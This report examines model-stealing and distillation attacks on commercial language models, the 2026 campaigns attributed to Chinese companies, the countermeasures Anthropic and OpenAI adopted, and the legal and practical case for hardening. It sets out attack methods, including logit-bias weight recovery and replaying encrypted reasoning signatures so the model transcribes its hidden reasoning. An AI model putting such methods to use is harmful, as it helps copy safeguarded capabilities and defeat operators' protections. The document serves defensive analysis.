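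Suppose a model has a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. If its hidden values are a and b, its four logits are a, b, a + b and 2a − b.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Third | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The third row of logits is twice the first row minus the second. Any further prompt would also give a combination of the first two rows, because the model has only two hidden numbers that change with the prompt. The rank of a table is the largest number of rows you can pick so that none can be built from the others, so the rank here stays at two however many prompts the attacker sends.

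The same reasoning works at full size. If Q is a table of *n* outputs and Z is the table of the *n* hidden states behind them, then Q = ZW<sup>T</sup>, and the rank of Q can't exceed *h*. An attacker who collects more than *h* varied outputs will see the rank stop rising at *h*. Real outputs contain small rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of others. The attacker therefore uses the singular value decomposition, which measures how much each independent direction contributes to the table. The first *h* values are large and the rest are close to zero.

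*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that this decomposition also reveals W itself, up to an unknown transformation. The transformation stays unknown because multiplying W by an invertible matrix and reversing this in the hidden states leaves the logits unchanged. On open models, where the researchers could check the result, the error was at least 100 times smaller than that of a random guess. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow down this transformation. Most language models rescale their hidden states to lie on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere, or ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only a rotation or reflection unknown.

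OpenAI's API reported probabilities for only the top few tokens, but it let users add a bias to any token's logit to make the model choose it more often. An attacker could use a large bias to push a token into the reported list, then subtract the bias to find its original logit. With five reported tokens, one of which served as a common reference point, each query revealed four new logits. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a width of 1,024, the attack would take about 13 million very short queries.

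Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layers of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20 in total. The models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048, respectively. The team also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response. As one defence, the researchers suggested stopping users from combining the bias with reported probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. An attacker could still use the bias alone and watch which token the model chooses, much like searching for a decision boundary from labels. This restriction has little effect on honest users, since few need both features in the same request.

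### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

Claims that Chinese companies were distilling American models predate the 2026 disclosures. According to Just Security, Microsoft's researchers saw people allegedly linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API as early as 2024. In February 2026, The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* reported that OpenAI had sent US lawmakers a memo accusing DeepSeek of using disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences. Google disclosed that a single campaign had sent its Gemini model over 100,000 requests. According to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*, Google blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge but didn't name any.

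Later that month, Anthropic published much larger figures in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which open many accounts and resell access to them.

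According to Anthropic, the accused companies wanted different things from Claude. MiniMax concentrated on programming and software tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which provides the scores needed for reinforcement learning. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked it to write reasoning that could have led to them. This produces training material that resembles a reasoning trace without extracting the real one.

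In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table gives the minimum number of exchanges Anthropic attributed to each company.

| Company | February account | September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
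| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | – | No figure |

Alibaba's alleged campaign was over nine times as large as the three in the February account combined. Anthropic said Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request, telling Claude to write its reasoning between tags before answering, and used the results to train its Qwen models.

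The US government made similar accusations. A White House memo in April, reported by ASIS International, described coordinated campaigns that used tens of thousands of proxy accounts. On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

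OpenAI disclosed another campaign on September 30. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI first noticed a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it counted 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but said it was unclear whether all of the activity was connected.

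### How well the accusations are supported

Anthropic gave the most detail about how it identified the companies. It matched IP addresses, and it used request metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Metadata from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic also compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. Other companies in the industry confirmed some of the findings. The evidence is plausible, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

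CyberScoop noted that OpenAI's post gave no technical evidence or reasoning for blaming Moonshot, and OpenAI declined to share more "for security reasons". Anthropic separately accused Moonshot of using nearly the same technique during the same months, which lends OpenAI's claim some support. But the two accounts may not be fully independent, since both companies share information about these attacks with others in the industry.

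The three agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic didn't release Sonnet 4.5 until September 2025, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies themselves state that DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. These errors are a reason not to rely on the lists of models, though they don't refute the general accusation.

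These accounts include little from the accused companies. CyberScoop asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply, and neither of Anthropic's disclosures includes a response from any company it names. The accusers also compete with the companies they accuse. In its February post, Anthropic used the findings to argue for restricting China's access to advanced chips.

It is also hard to know how much the copied answers contributed to the finished models. The number of exchanges shows how much material someone collected, but not how much of it they used or how much it improved their model. Finding out would require the accused companies' training records, or an experiment training the same model with and without the material.

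### Why limits on each account fail

Anthropic's February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns as a whole, but if they lasted a month, the average account sent about 22 requests a day, which a programmer can easily do. Figures from the other disclosures give similar results.

| Campaign | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
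| Anthropic's February total | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in all |
| OpenAI, July 24 and 25 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 4 in two days |
| Moonshot, customer requests passed to Claude | 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 in ten days |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 1,500 | 267 in 20 days |
| Alibaba at its peak | 3 million | 3,500 | 857 in one day |

Only Alibaba's accounts look busy, and even 857 requests in a day is normal for a company with a product built on the API, or for software working through a long task by itself.

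Even with a limit of 100 exchanges a day each, 24,000 accounts could collect 16 million exchanges in a week. To make that take a year, Anthropic would have had to limit each account to fewer than two exchanges a day, which would make the service useless. A lower limit also encourages copiers to open more accounts. Anthropic reported in February that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

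An average can hide heavy users. According to the February report, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, an average of at least 3,400 each. A per-account limit might have slowed those accounts until Moonshot opened more.

Operators therefore have to recognise which accounts belong together. Anthropic noticed DeepSeek's accounts because they shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and took turns, as if a program were dividing work among them. Repeated prompts can also reveal a campaign. Anthropic saw variations of one request for expert data analysis, harmless on its own, arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The three agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and comparing records across AI companies and cloud providers, since copiers spread their requests over many of them.

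Proxy services make copying harder to detect by mixing a copier's requests with those of unrelated customers. Some of the alleged copiers also used requests written by ordinary people. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved the exchanges for training. One customer, whose data suggested links to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records in the belief that a Chinese model was analysing them. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' past conversations through Claude. A detector such as PRADA, which looks for artificial queries, would miss this traffic because real people wrote the questions for their own purposes.

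SenseTime allegedly bought some of its material from intermediaries between users and Claude that had recorded conversations. A query limit can't stop such a sale because the answers have already left the operator's server, and the buyer may never need an account.

### How copiers read hidden reasoning

Many of these campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning traces, which Anthropic shows users only as summaries. A long task can take many requests, and the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Anthropic's API therefore returns a signature, a code that stands for the hidden reasoning, and the user's software sends it back with the next request.

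Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly exploited this as follows:

1. Ask Claude a question and save the signature that comes with the answer.
2. Start a new conversation and insert the signature.
3. Ask Claude to turn it back into text.

Attackers can copy a model's encrypted reasoning without breaking the encryption, because the model can read the reasoning and be prompted to repeat it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes the same approach. CyberScoop reported that outside researchers told OpenAI about a similar weakness in August, and that OpenAI believes other companies' models have it too.

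Anthropic saw one company send over 12,000 requests, each using a different method to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, but the company used the successful methods in a larger campaign. Another company got Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. These attacks are a harder test than most laboratory experiments because the attackers are strongly motivated and adapt their methods.

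### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic announced a set of countermeasures in October 2026, some of which were already running. The first ties reasoning to its original conversation, as OpenAI's system does. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says the API makes two checks when it receives earlier reasoning. The first is whether the current model may read it, since older models can't read reasoning from the newest ones. The second is whether anything before the reasoning has changed, including the instructions, the list of tools and all earlier messages. If anything has changed, the API either rejects the request or discards the reasoning, depending on the developer's setting. This prevents a copier from placing old reasoning in a new conversation and asking for a transcript of it.

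The second check applies by default only to accounts created since August 31, 2026, and only on some recent models. Anthropic presumably wanted to spare existing customers a sudden change, but exempting older accounts makes them more valuable to copiers. Anthropic says proxy services often use API credentials stolen from legitimate companies. Many of those companies' accounts will be old enough to escape the check.

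Anthropic also uses classifiers to catch requests that try to extract reasoning. 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report on the October announcement, describes a two-stage system that runs on Anthropic's main commercial models and has blocked requests to translate reasoning or write it between tags. *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage design for Anthropic's safeguards against other kinds of misuse. There, a program that needs very little computation checks the model's internal activity during every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more powerful classifier, which checks both sides of the conversation. This adds only about 1% to the computation required, because the second classifier rarely runs. The classifiers for distillation may differ in detail.

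Accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning face stricter usage limits, and since September 24 Anthropic has charged for many requests that it blocks. Without a charge, a copier could try thousands of methods and pay only for those that work. But the charge may be a weak deterrent. If a blocked request cost five cents, the 12,000 trials would have cost $600, which is trivial for a company developing a large model. Copiers who use a stolen card or API key don't pay the charge themselves.

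Bans are probably more disruptive. Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some within two hours of the start of an attack. At Alibaba's peak rate, an account can collect about 70 exchanges in two hours, so a copier would need over 200,000 accounts, instead of 24,000, to collect 16 million exchanges. The increase matters if accounts are expensive or slow to create, so Anthropic has tightened its checks on applicants for educational, research and start-up accounts, which copiers often exploited. It can also require suspicious users to prove their identity.

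OpenAI took similar steps after the July campaign against its models. It banned the accounts involved, improved its checks on new users and fixed the fault that had let the copiers move encrypted reasoning between conversations. DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, reports that OpenAI bans between several thousand and tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation. If that is right, copiers are still replacing banned accounts in large numbers.

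### What the 90 to 99% fall measures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the company's new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, states more precisely that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

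The figure therefore counts hidden reasoning, but copiers can also learn from ordinary answers and summaries. In Anthropic's test, a student model scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark after training on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8, and 71.8% after training on summaries. A company could still build a useful copy after losing access to nearly all the hidden reasoning.

The range from 90% to 99% is also wide. A 99% drop in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 1.5 million, while a 90% drop would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in all the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February.

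Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. If some copiers switched to methods that its systems miss, the measured total would fall even if the real total did not. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that the figure is an internal estimate. Anthropic also acknowledges that it hasn't yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new protections together, and that it doesn't know how long the reduction will last. Still, the figure measures real copying attempts, whereas OpenAI's published success rates come from simulated attacks.

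When copying attempts against one company's models fall, the attackers may have moved to another company's models. Anthropic reported that Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Zhipu's employees chose those models because they considered the safeguards weaker. For this reason, Anthropic has urged other AI companies to adopt similar defences.

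None of these measures can undo copying that has already happened. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning in three versions of Qwen, and the three agencies allege that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. If a company publishes the weights of such a model, people can download it, keep it and distil it further. Blocking the company's accounts only limits what goes into its next model. That may still help a lot while American models are improving quickly, because a copy of last year's model soon becomes much less useful.

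### Costs to honest users and to revenue

Anthropic reports that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. OpenAI runs similar checks on requests and answers but has not published a false positive rate.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 wrongly blocked requests in every million. The risk is higher for people who use Claude for long automated tasks. If a task takes 500 requests and each has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there is a 39% chance that at least one will be blocked. The errors probably cluster, so most users would see none, while someone who works on reasoning traces or translates a lot of model output might see many. Customers also pay for blocked requests, including those blocked by mistake.

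If one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning and the classifiers catch every attempt, a 0.1% false positive rate would produce about ten false alarms for every correct one. Operators therefore have good reason to ban accounts only after repeated alarms or other evidence.

Tying reasoning to its conversation affects developers more than the classifiers do. As with OpenAI's version, developers have to rewrite programs that shorten or edit earlier parts of a conversation. On a new account, even updating the date in the instructions or adding a tool invalidates the reasoning that follows. Developers can miss the problem because those with older accounts see no errors, while their customers with newer accounts do. Software that switches to a cheaper model partway through a task may also lose the better model's reasoning for those requests. Anthropic's own products need no changes,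 and neither do programs that only add messages to a conversation.

The three agencies recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. An honest customer mistaken for a copier can complain or try again after getting an error message, but may never notice that an answer is slightly worse. The agencies also report that Chinese companies have sophisticated methods of checking answers for such countermeasures, so copiers might notice the alterations more often than honest customers do.

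Identity checks make a service less convenient and less private. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described a general trade-off between preventing misuse and making products easy to use. A company that asked every new customer for identification would have far fewer fraudulent accounts but would lose some honest customers to competitors that didn't ask.

Operators lose revenue when they block copying campaigns. According to 许, Anthropic has turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and describes the lost revenue as meaningful. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, each trillion tokens would bring in $5 million. The actual loss is smaller if some accounts used stolen cards, because the cardholders can reclaim the money. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing, because defences are expensive and illicit distillers pay for what they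 use.

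## What surveys, regulators and courts say about the need for hardening

Anthropic and OpenAI harden their models because they have seen rivals copying them. Most organisations that run a model have no evidence that anyone has copied theirs, and surveys suggest that few have prepared for attacks that reveal a model's decision logic or training data.

### What practitioners report

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations, mostly in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare and government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, only three secured their machine-learning systems against attack. When asked which attack would hurt them most, ten organisations chose poisoning (corrupting the training data), six model stealing, four model inversion and three membership inference. Only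 six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" and was mainly worried about phishing and malware.

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had got around their AI systems. Twenty-four said yes, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three involved inputs that made a model err, and two involved corrupted training data. Nobody clearly described a stolen model or a membership attack. One respondent mentioned users who tried different comments on an abuse filter and told each other what got through, which is a crude way to search for the filter's decision boundary.

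These answers may mean that copying and membership inference were rare, or that victims didn't notice them. A copier's queries can look like ordinary use, and someone who identifies a patient from a model's answers has no reason to tell the hospital.

A later survey, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023), measured exposure instead of incidents. The researchers asked 271 practitioners how many queries an outsider could send to their model and compared the answers with the number used in 40 published papers on model stealing.

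| Queries allowed or needed | Practitioners' models | Papers on model stealing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | About 16% | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 16 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 10 |
| Unlimited | About 16% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most published attacks would therefore fail against most of these models, unless the attacker could open more accounts. But a limit of 100 queries doesn't protect a simple model. About 27% of the practitioners worked with only 10 to 100 input features, and an attacker can copy a logistic regression with 50 features from 51 exact scores. About 35% of the models allowed the access needed for copying, and 37% allowed the access needed for membership inference. Practitioners who knew more about AI security didn't restrict access more than the others.

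That survey ended in July 2023, and academic surveys since then have been small. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) covers only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Participants who had studied cybersecurity worried more about attacks on machine learning, but the sample is too small to establish much.

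IBM's annual study of data breaches is much larger. IBM (2025) reported that 13% of organisations had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and another 8% didn't know whether they had. The law firm Alston & Bird reports that the 13% figure rose to 21% in the 2026 edition. But all 602 organisations in that edition had already suffered a data breach of some kind, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), so the share among organisations in general is probably lower.

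In 2026, IBM also found that model inversion was the most expensive type of AI incident, with an average loss of $6.07 million. IBM defines inversion broadly, as using a model to infer or reconstruct sensitive training data. A victim could easily confuse this with an attack that persuades a chatbot to reveal documents it can look up. Training defences wouldn't prevent that second kind of attack.

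*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors' policies handle reports of weaknesses. It found that 36% of the vendors had no public channel for reporting a security flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. Nine of the ten policies that mentioned model extraction accepted reports of it, probably because it threatens the vendor's own property. Only three of the eleven that mentioned jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety training) accepted reports of it, yet researchers have used jailbreaks to recover books from commercial models.

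### What regulators ask for

European data protection law covers personal data but not anonymous information, so a developer's duties depend partly on whether a trained model counts as anonymous. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, set out a test in *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the data directly or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

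The EDPB asks regulators to judge each model on evidence, such as how the developer selected the data, whether training used differential privacy (DP), and how well the model resisted membership inference, inversion and other attacks. This rejected the simpler view of Hamburg's data protection authority, which had argued earlier in 2024 that language models don't store personal data at all because their weights contain only fragments of text and the relationships between them.

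The opinion gives no number for "insignificant", and the choice of measure could decide whether a model counts as anonymous. Aerni and colleagues found that an attack on an undefended model can identify few training records overall but find the most vulnerable one almost every time. A regulator who looked only at the average might accept such a model, but one who considered each person separately would not.

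France's regulator, the CNIL, added in 2025 that a product built on a model that isn't anonymous may fall outside data protection law if its developer shows that users are very unlikely to extract personal data from it. A company could therefore rely partly on safeguards around the model, such as filters and restricted access, but only while it keeps the weights private.

NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226, 2025) arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, with ε and the unit of privacy at the top. These depend on the parts below, which include correct software, secure storage and control over who sees the raw data. For example, if a hospital trains a model with ε = 1 but leaves the patient files on an open server, the patients' data is still exposed. The guidelines help buyers question claims about differential privacy, but don't set one value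 of ε for every use.

The EU's AI Act also requires security measures for high-risk systems. In their 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues point out that Article 15 requires measures against specific attacks only "where appropriate". They consider this qualification crucial because an attack that threatens one system may be impossible against another. A separate, voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose models calls for proportionate technical measures to stop a model from unlawfully reproducing copyrighted training material.

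### Court rulings on memorised works

Courts have reached different conclusions about whether a model's weights can contain a copy of a work. In *GEMA v OpenAI* (November 2025), a regional court in Munich ruled that they can. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT produced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. The court considered the lyrics too long and distinctive for this to be chance. It concluded that the weights contained the lyrics and that this was reproduction under copyright law.

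The court held that German law's exception for text and data mining covers copies made to analyse works but not a lasting copy inside the finished model. It also held that OpenAI, not the users who had asked for the lyrics, was responsible for their appearance in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

A week earlier, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London had ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because the model didn't store or reproduce them. Getty had already dropped its claim about training, for lack of evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about the model's outputs after Stability blocked the relevant prompts. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

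The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich court had outputs that matched the lyrics, whereas Getty didn't argue that Stable Diffusion's weights stored its photographs. Getty argued that a model could be an infringing copy without storing any, if making the model in the UK would have infringed copyright.

American judges have focused more on the text that users receive. In *Bartz v Anthropic* (June 2025), the judge assumed that Claude had memorised books, but noted that Anthropic's filters kept infringing text from users and that the plaintiffs hadn't complained of any such outputs. In *Kadrey v Meta*, decided the same week, the judge noted that even prompts designed to extract text got no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book from Meta's model. Both companies won on training, although Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated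 copies. A court could rule differently if plaintiffs showed that a model can output nearly complete novels, which Ahmed and colleagues later recovered from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

An output filter can reduce a company's legal risk under the American reasoning, but under the Munich court's, the copy in the weights is unlawful even if the filter works perfectly. The company would then need to prevent memorisation by removing duplicates from the training data or changing how it trains the model.

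### The case for hardening

The strongest reason to harden models is to protect sensitive records. Attacks on fine-tuned language models have identified over 90% of the training records with few false positives. Patients can't change a leaked diagnosis as they could a leaked password, and they bear the harm despite having no say in the model's security. A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence that records are safe, because neither the hospital nor the patient would normally find out about a leak.

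If a model isn't anonymous, people may have legal rights over their data in it, including a right to deletion in some circumstances. Removing the influence of one person's data from a trained model is difficult, so it may be easier to limit memorisation from the start.

The main argument for hardening the most capable models is safety. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, warns that copiers can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures. Anthropic and OpenAI make the same argument. To train a student model, a copier needs only the answers the original gives, and can leave out its refusals. In OpenAI's experiment, student models trained on programming and defensive security work became better at exploiting software flaws. If the copier then publishes the student's weights, nobody can withdraw them.

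Wildeford and Bearman write in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that some companies decide whether a model is safe to release by asking how much risk it adds to what is already available. They argue that a capable copy without safeguards raises that baseline, so other companies can justify riskier releases, and companies that invest in safety lose customers to those that don't.

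Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) adds a military concern, citing dozens of Chinese army contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The contracts show that the army wants these models, but not that training on copied answers made them useful. Wildeford and Bearman acknowledge that how much capability distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed", because combining another model's answers with one's own training data is a hard research problem.

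### The case for doing less

Many models are trained on data that isn't sensitive. When Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners about membership inference in 2022, nine dismissed it because their training data wasn't sensitive, and one pointed out that the data was public anyway. This is a good reason to skip differential privacy for a model trained on published weather records, but a weaker one for a model trained on web text, which can include personal details that someone posted without permission or has since deleted.

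Distillation is also ordinary practice. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, notes that some developers, including OpenAI, offer customers tools for it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and that the research institute Ai2 trained its Olmo models on the outputs of open and closed models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk replied that AI companies generally do this. Strict defences could therefore obstruct much legitimate research.

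Critics also consider the complaints hypocritical. Just Security acknowledges the objection that American companies trained their own models on material from the internet, often in ways that may have been unlawful. This weakens the companies' moral claim to their models' answers, but a copy without safeguards is still just as dangerous.

Hardening the interface also protects against only one way of losing secrets. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, argues that distillation can't be used to steal a whole model, and that several other factors are at least as important to China's progress. Query limits would not have prevented the incidents she lists. A hacker read OpenAI's internal messages in 2023, a Google employee was convicted of taking confidential files about AI chips, and in 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, a supplier of training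 data.

For most organisations, basic access control is probably a better first investment than hardening. IBM found in 2026 that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, while ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* puts the share of organisations using any such controls at 40%. If both figures measure the same thing, about 4% of organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with about 32% of those without. Organisations that neglect access control probably neglect other precautions too, so the controls may not explain the whole difference.

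Joos (2026) reports from the same study that AI incidents rarely begin with the model, and that attackers often get in through a compromised API, a connected application or a badly configured cloud service. But access control can't stop an authorised customer from copying a model, or protect the training data of a model that anyone may use.

### Conflicts with openness

People affected by a model's decision often want to know the reasons, but explanations can make the model much easier to copy. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) studies explanations based on gradients, which show how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a linear model, one such explanation reveals every weight. If the bank in the earlier example told an applicant that each extra £1,000 of income adds 0.1 to the score and each extra £1,000 of debt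 subtracts 0.2, the applicant could work out the rest of the formula from their score.

Milli and colleagues proved that an attacker can recover a neural network with one hidden layer from its gradients, and that the number of gradients needed doesn't depend on how many inputs the network has. In their experiments, attacks that used explanations needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than attacks that used only predictions.

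Explanations in plain language can also reveal a model's decision logic. If the bank tells a debt-free applicant that an income of £20,000 would have been enough, it gives away a point on the decision boundary that an attacker would otherwise need about 20 queries to find. The bank could say only that the applicant's income was too low, but this is less useful to someone deciding whether to apply again.

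In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about automated credit checks, the EU's highest court ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind a decision about them, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. A company can't automatically refuse to explain a decision because it fears for its trade secrets. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

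Outside auditors need many queries, just as copiers do. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the bank approves 50% of applicants from one group but only 45% from another. To detect that gap reliably with a standard statistical test, the auditor needs about 1,600 random applications from each group. Copying the model from its labels takes about 40 queries, so any query limit that allows the audit also allows the copying. Audits for memorisation look even more suspicious. Ahmed and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 thousands of altered instructions for a single book, and an operator might well have banned them for it.

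Operators can reduce this conflict by approving auditors in advance and exempting them from limits, though this lets a company choose its own critics. They can also promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules, which is known as a safe harbour. Piao and colleagues found such a promise in 67% of the policies that mention AI and 18% of the others, or only about a fifth of all the vendors they studied. Toner suggests that auditors could work inside a company's offices under a confidentiality agreement, and argues that the information of most public interest, such as safety test results, overlaps little with trade secrets.

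O'Shei argues that customers who can't read an agent's reasoning may notice too late that it has stopped following instructions. Whether hiding the reasoning is worth this loss depends on how well it prevents distillation. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) report in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that, after further training with reinforcement learning, a student model's reasoning improved as much from simple attacks using data easily available from current APIs as from attacks that extracted the full hidden traces.

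In OpenAI's experiment, by contrast, students trained on full traces still outperformed those trained on summaries after reinforcement learning, at least when the students could reason at length. The two results may differ because OpenAI trained its student directly on summaries, while a cleverer attacker can reconstruct approximate traces from the available information. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that any defence that leaks enough information to allow this reconstruction is likely to be ineffective. If they are right, customers are giving up a useful safeguard for little benefit.

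An operator could offer full reasoning traces to customers whose identity it has checked and whose agents can do serious damage, such as deleting a company's files. This would leave some risk of copying, but the operator would know whom to hold responsible. Operators can also monitor the reasoning themselves, though they know less than their customers about what the agents are supposed to do.

### Deciding a particular case

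An operator can work out how much hardening a model needs by asking:

1. Would it harm anyone if an attacker recovered a training record, or learned that it was in the data?
2. Who can query the model, and do they already have access to the same information?
3. Will the weights stay private?
4. What could someone do with a copy that they couldn't do with another available model?
5. Who needs explanations, test access or reasoning traces, and what would happen without them?

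For a **hospital classifier** trained on patient records, the answer to the first question is clearly yes. If the only users are doctors who can already open those records, secure logins and a record of who uses the model may be enough. If the hospital shares the model with other institutions or offers it to the public, the risk rises sharply, and the hospital should train with DP-SGD, treat each patient as the unit of privacy, and test the model by attacking it with the most unusual records. It should also check accuracy on rare conditions, because a model trained this way that misses them could do more harm than a leak. Protecting the decision logic matters less, so unless a copy of the model would help someone commit fraud, the hospital can explain the model's decisions freely and keep providing the probability scores that doctors need.

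An **open-weight model** has no decision logic to protect, so its developer can publish explanations and allow any audit. The developer can protect the training data only before release, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. If the model is trained on web text, the developer should remove personal records and duplicates, and perhaps leave some tokens out of the training loss. The developer should then try to extract text using methods available to anyone with the weights, including further fine-tuning. If the data includes private messages or medical notes, differential privacy is the only defence with a guarantee that still holds after publication. If it reduces accuracy too much, the developer should leave those records out or keep the weights private. The Munich ruling also makes it risky to publish a model that can reproduce copyrighted works.

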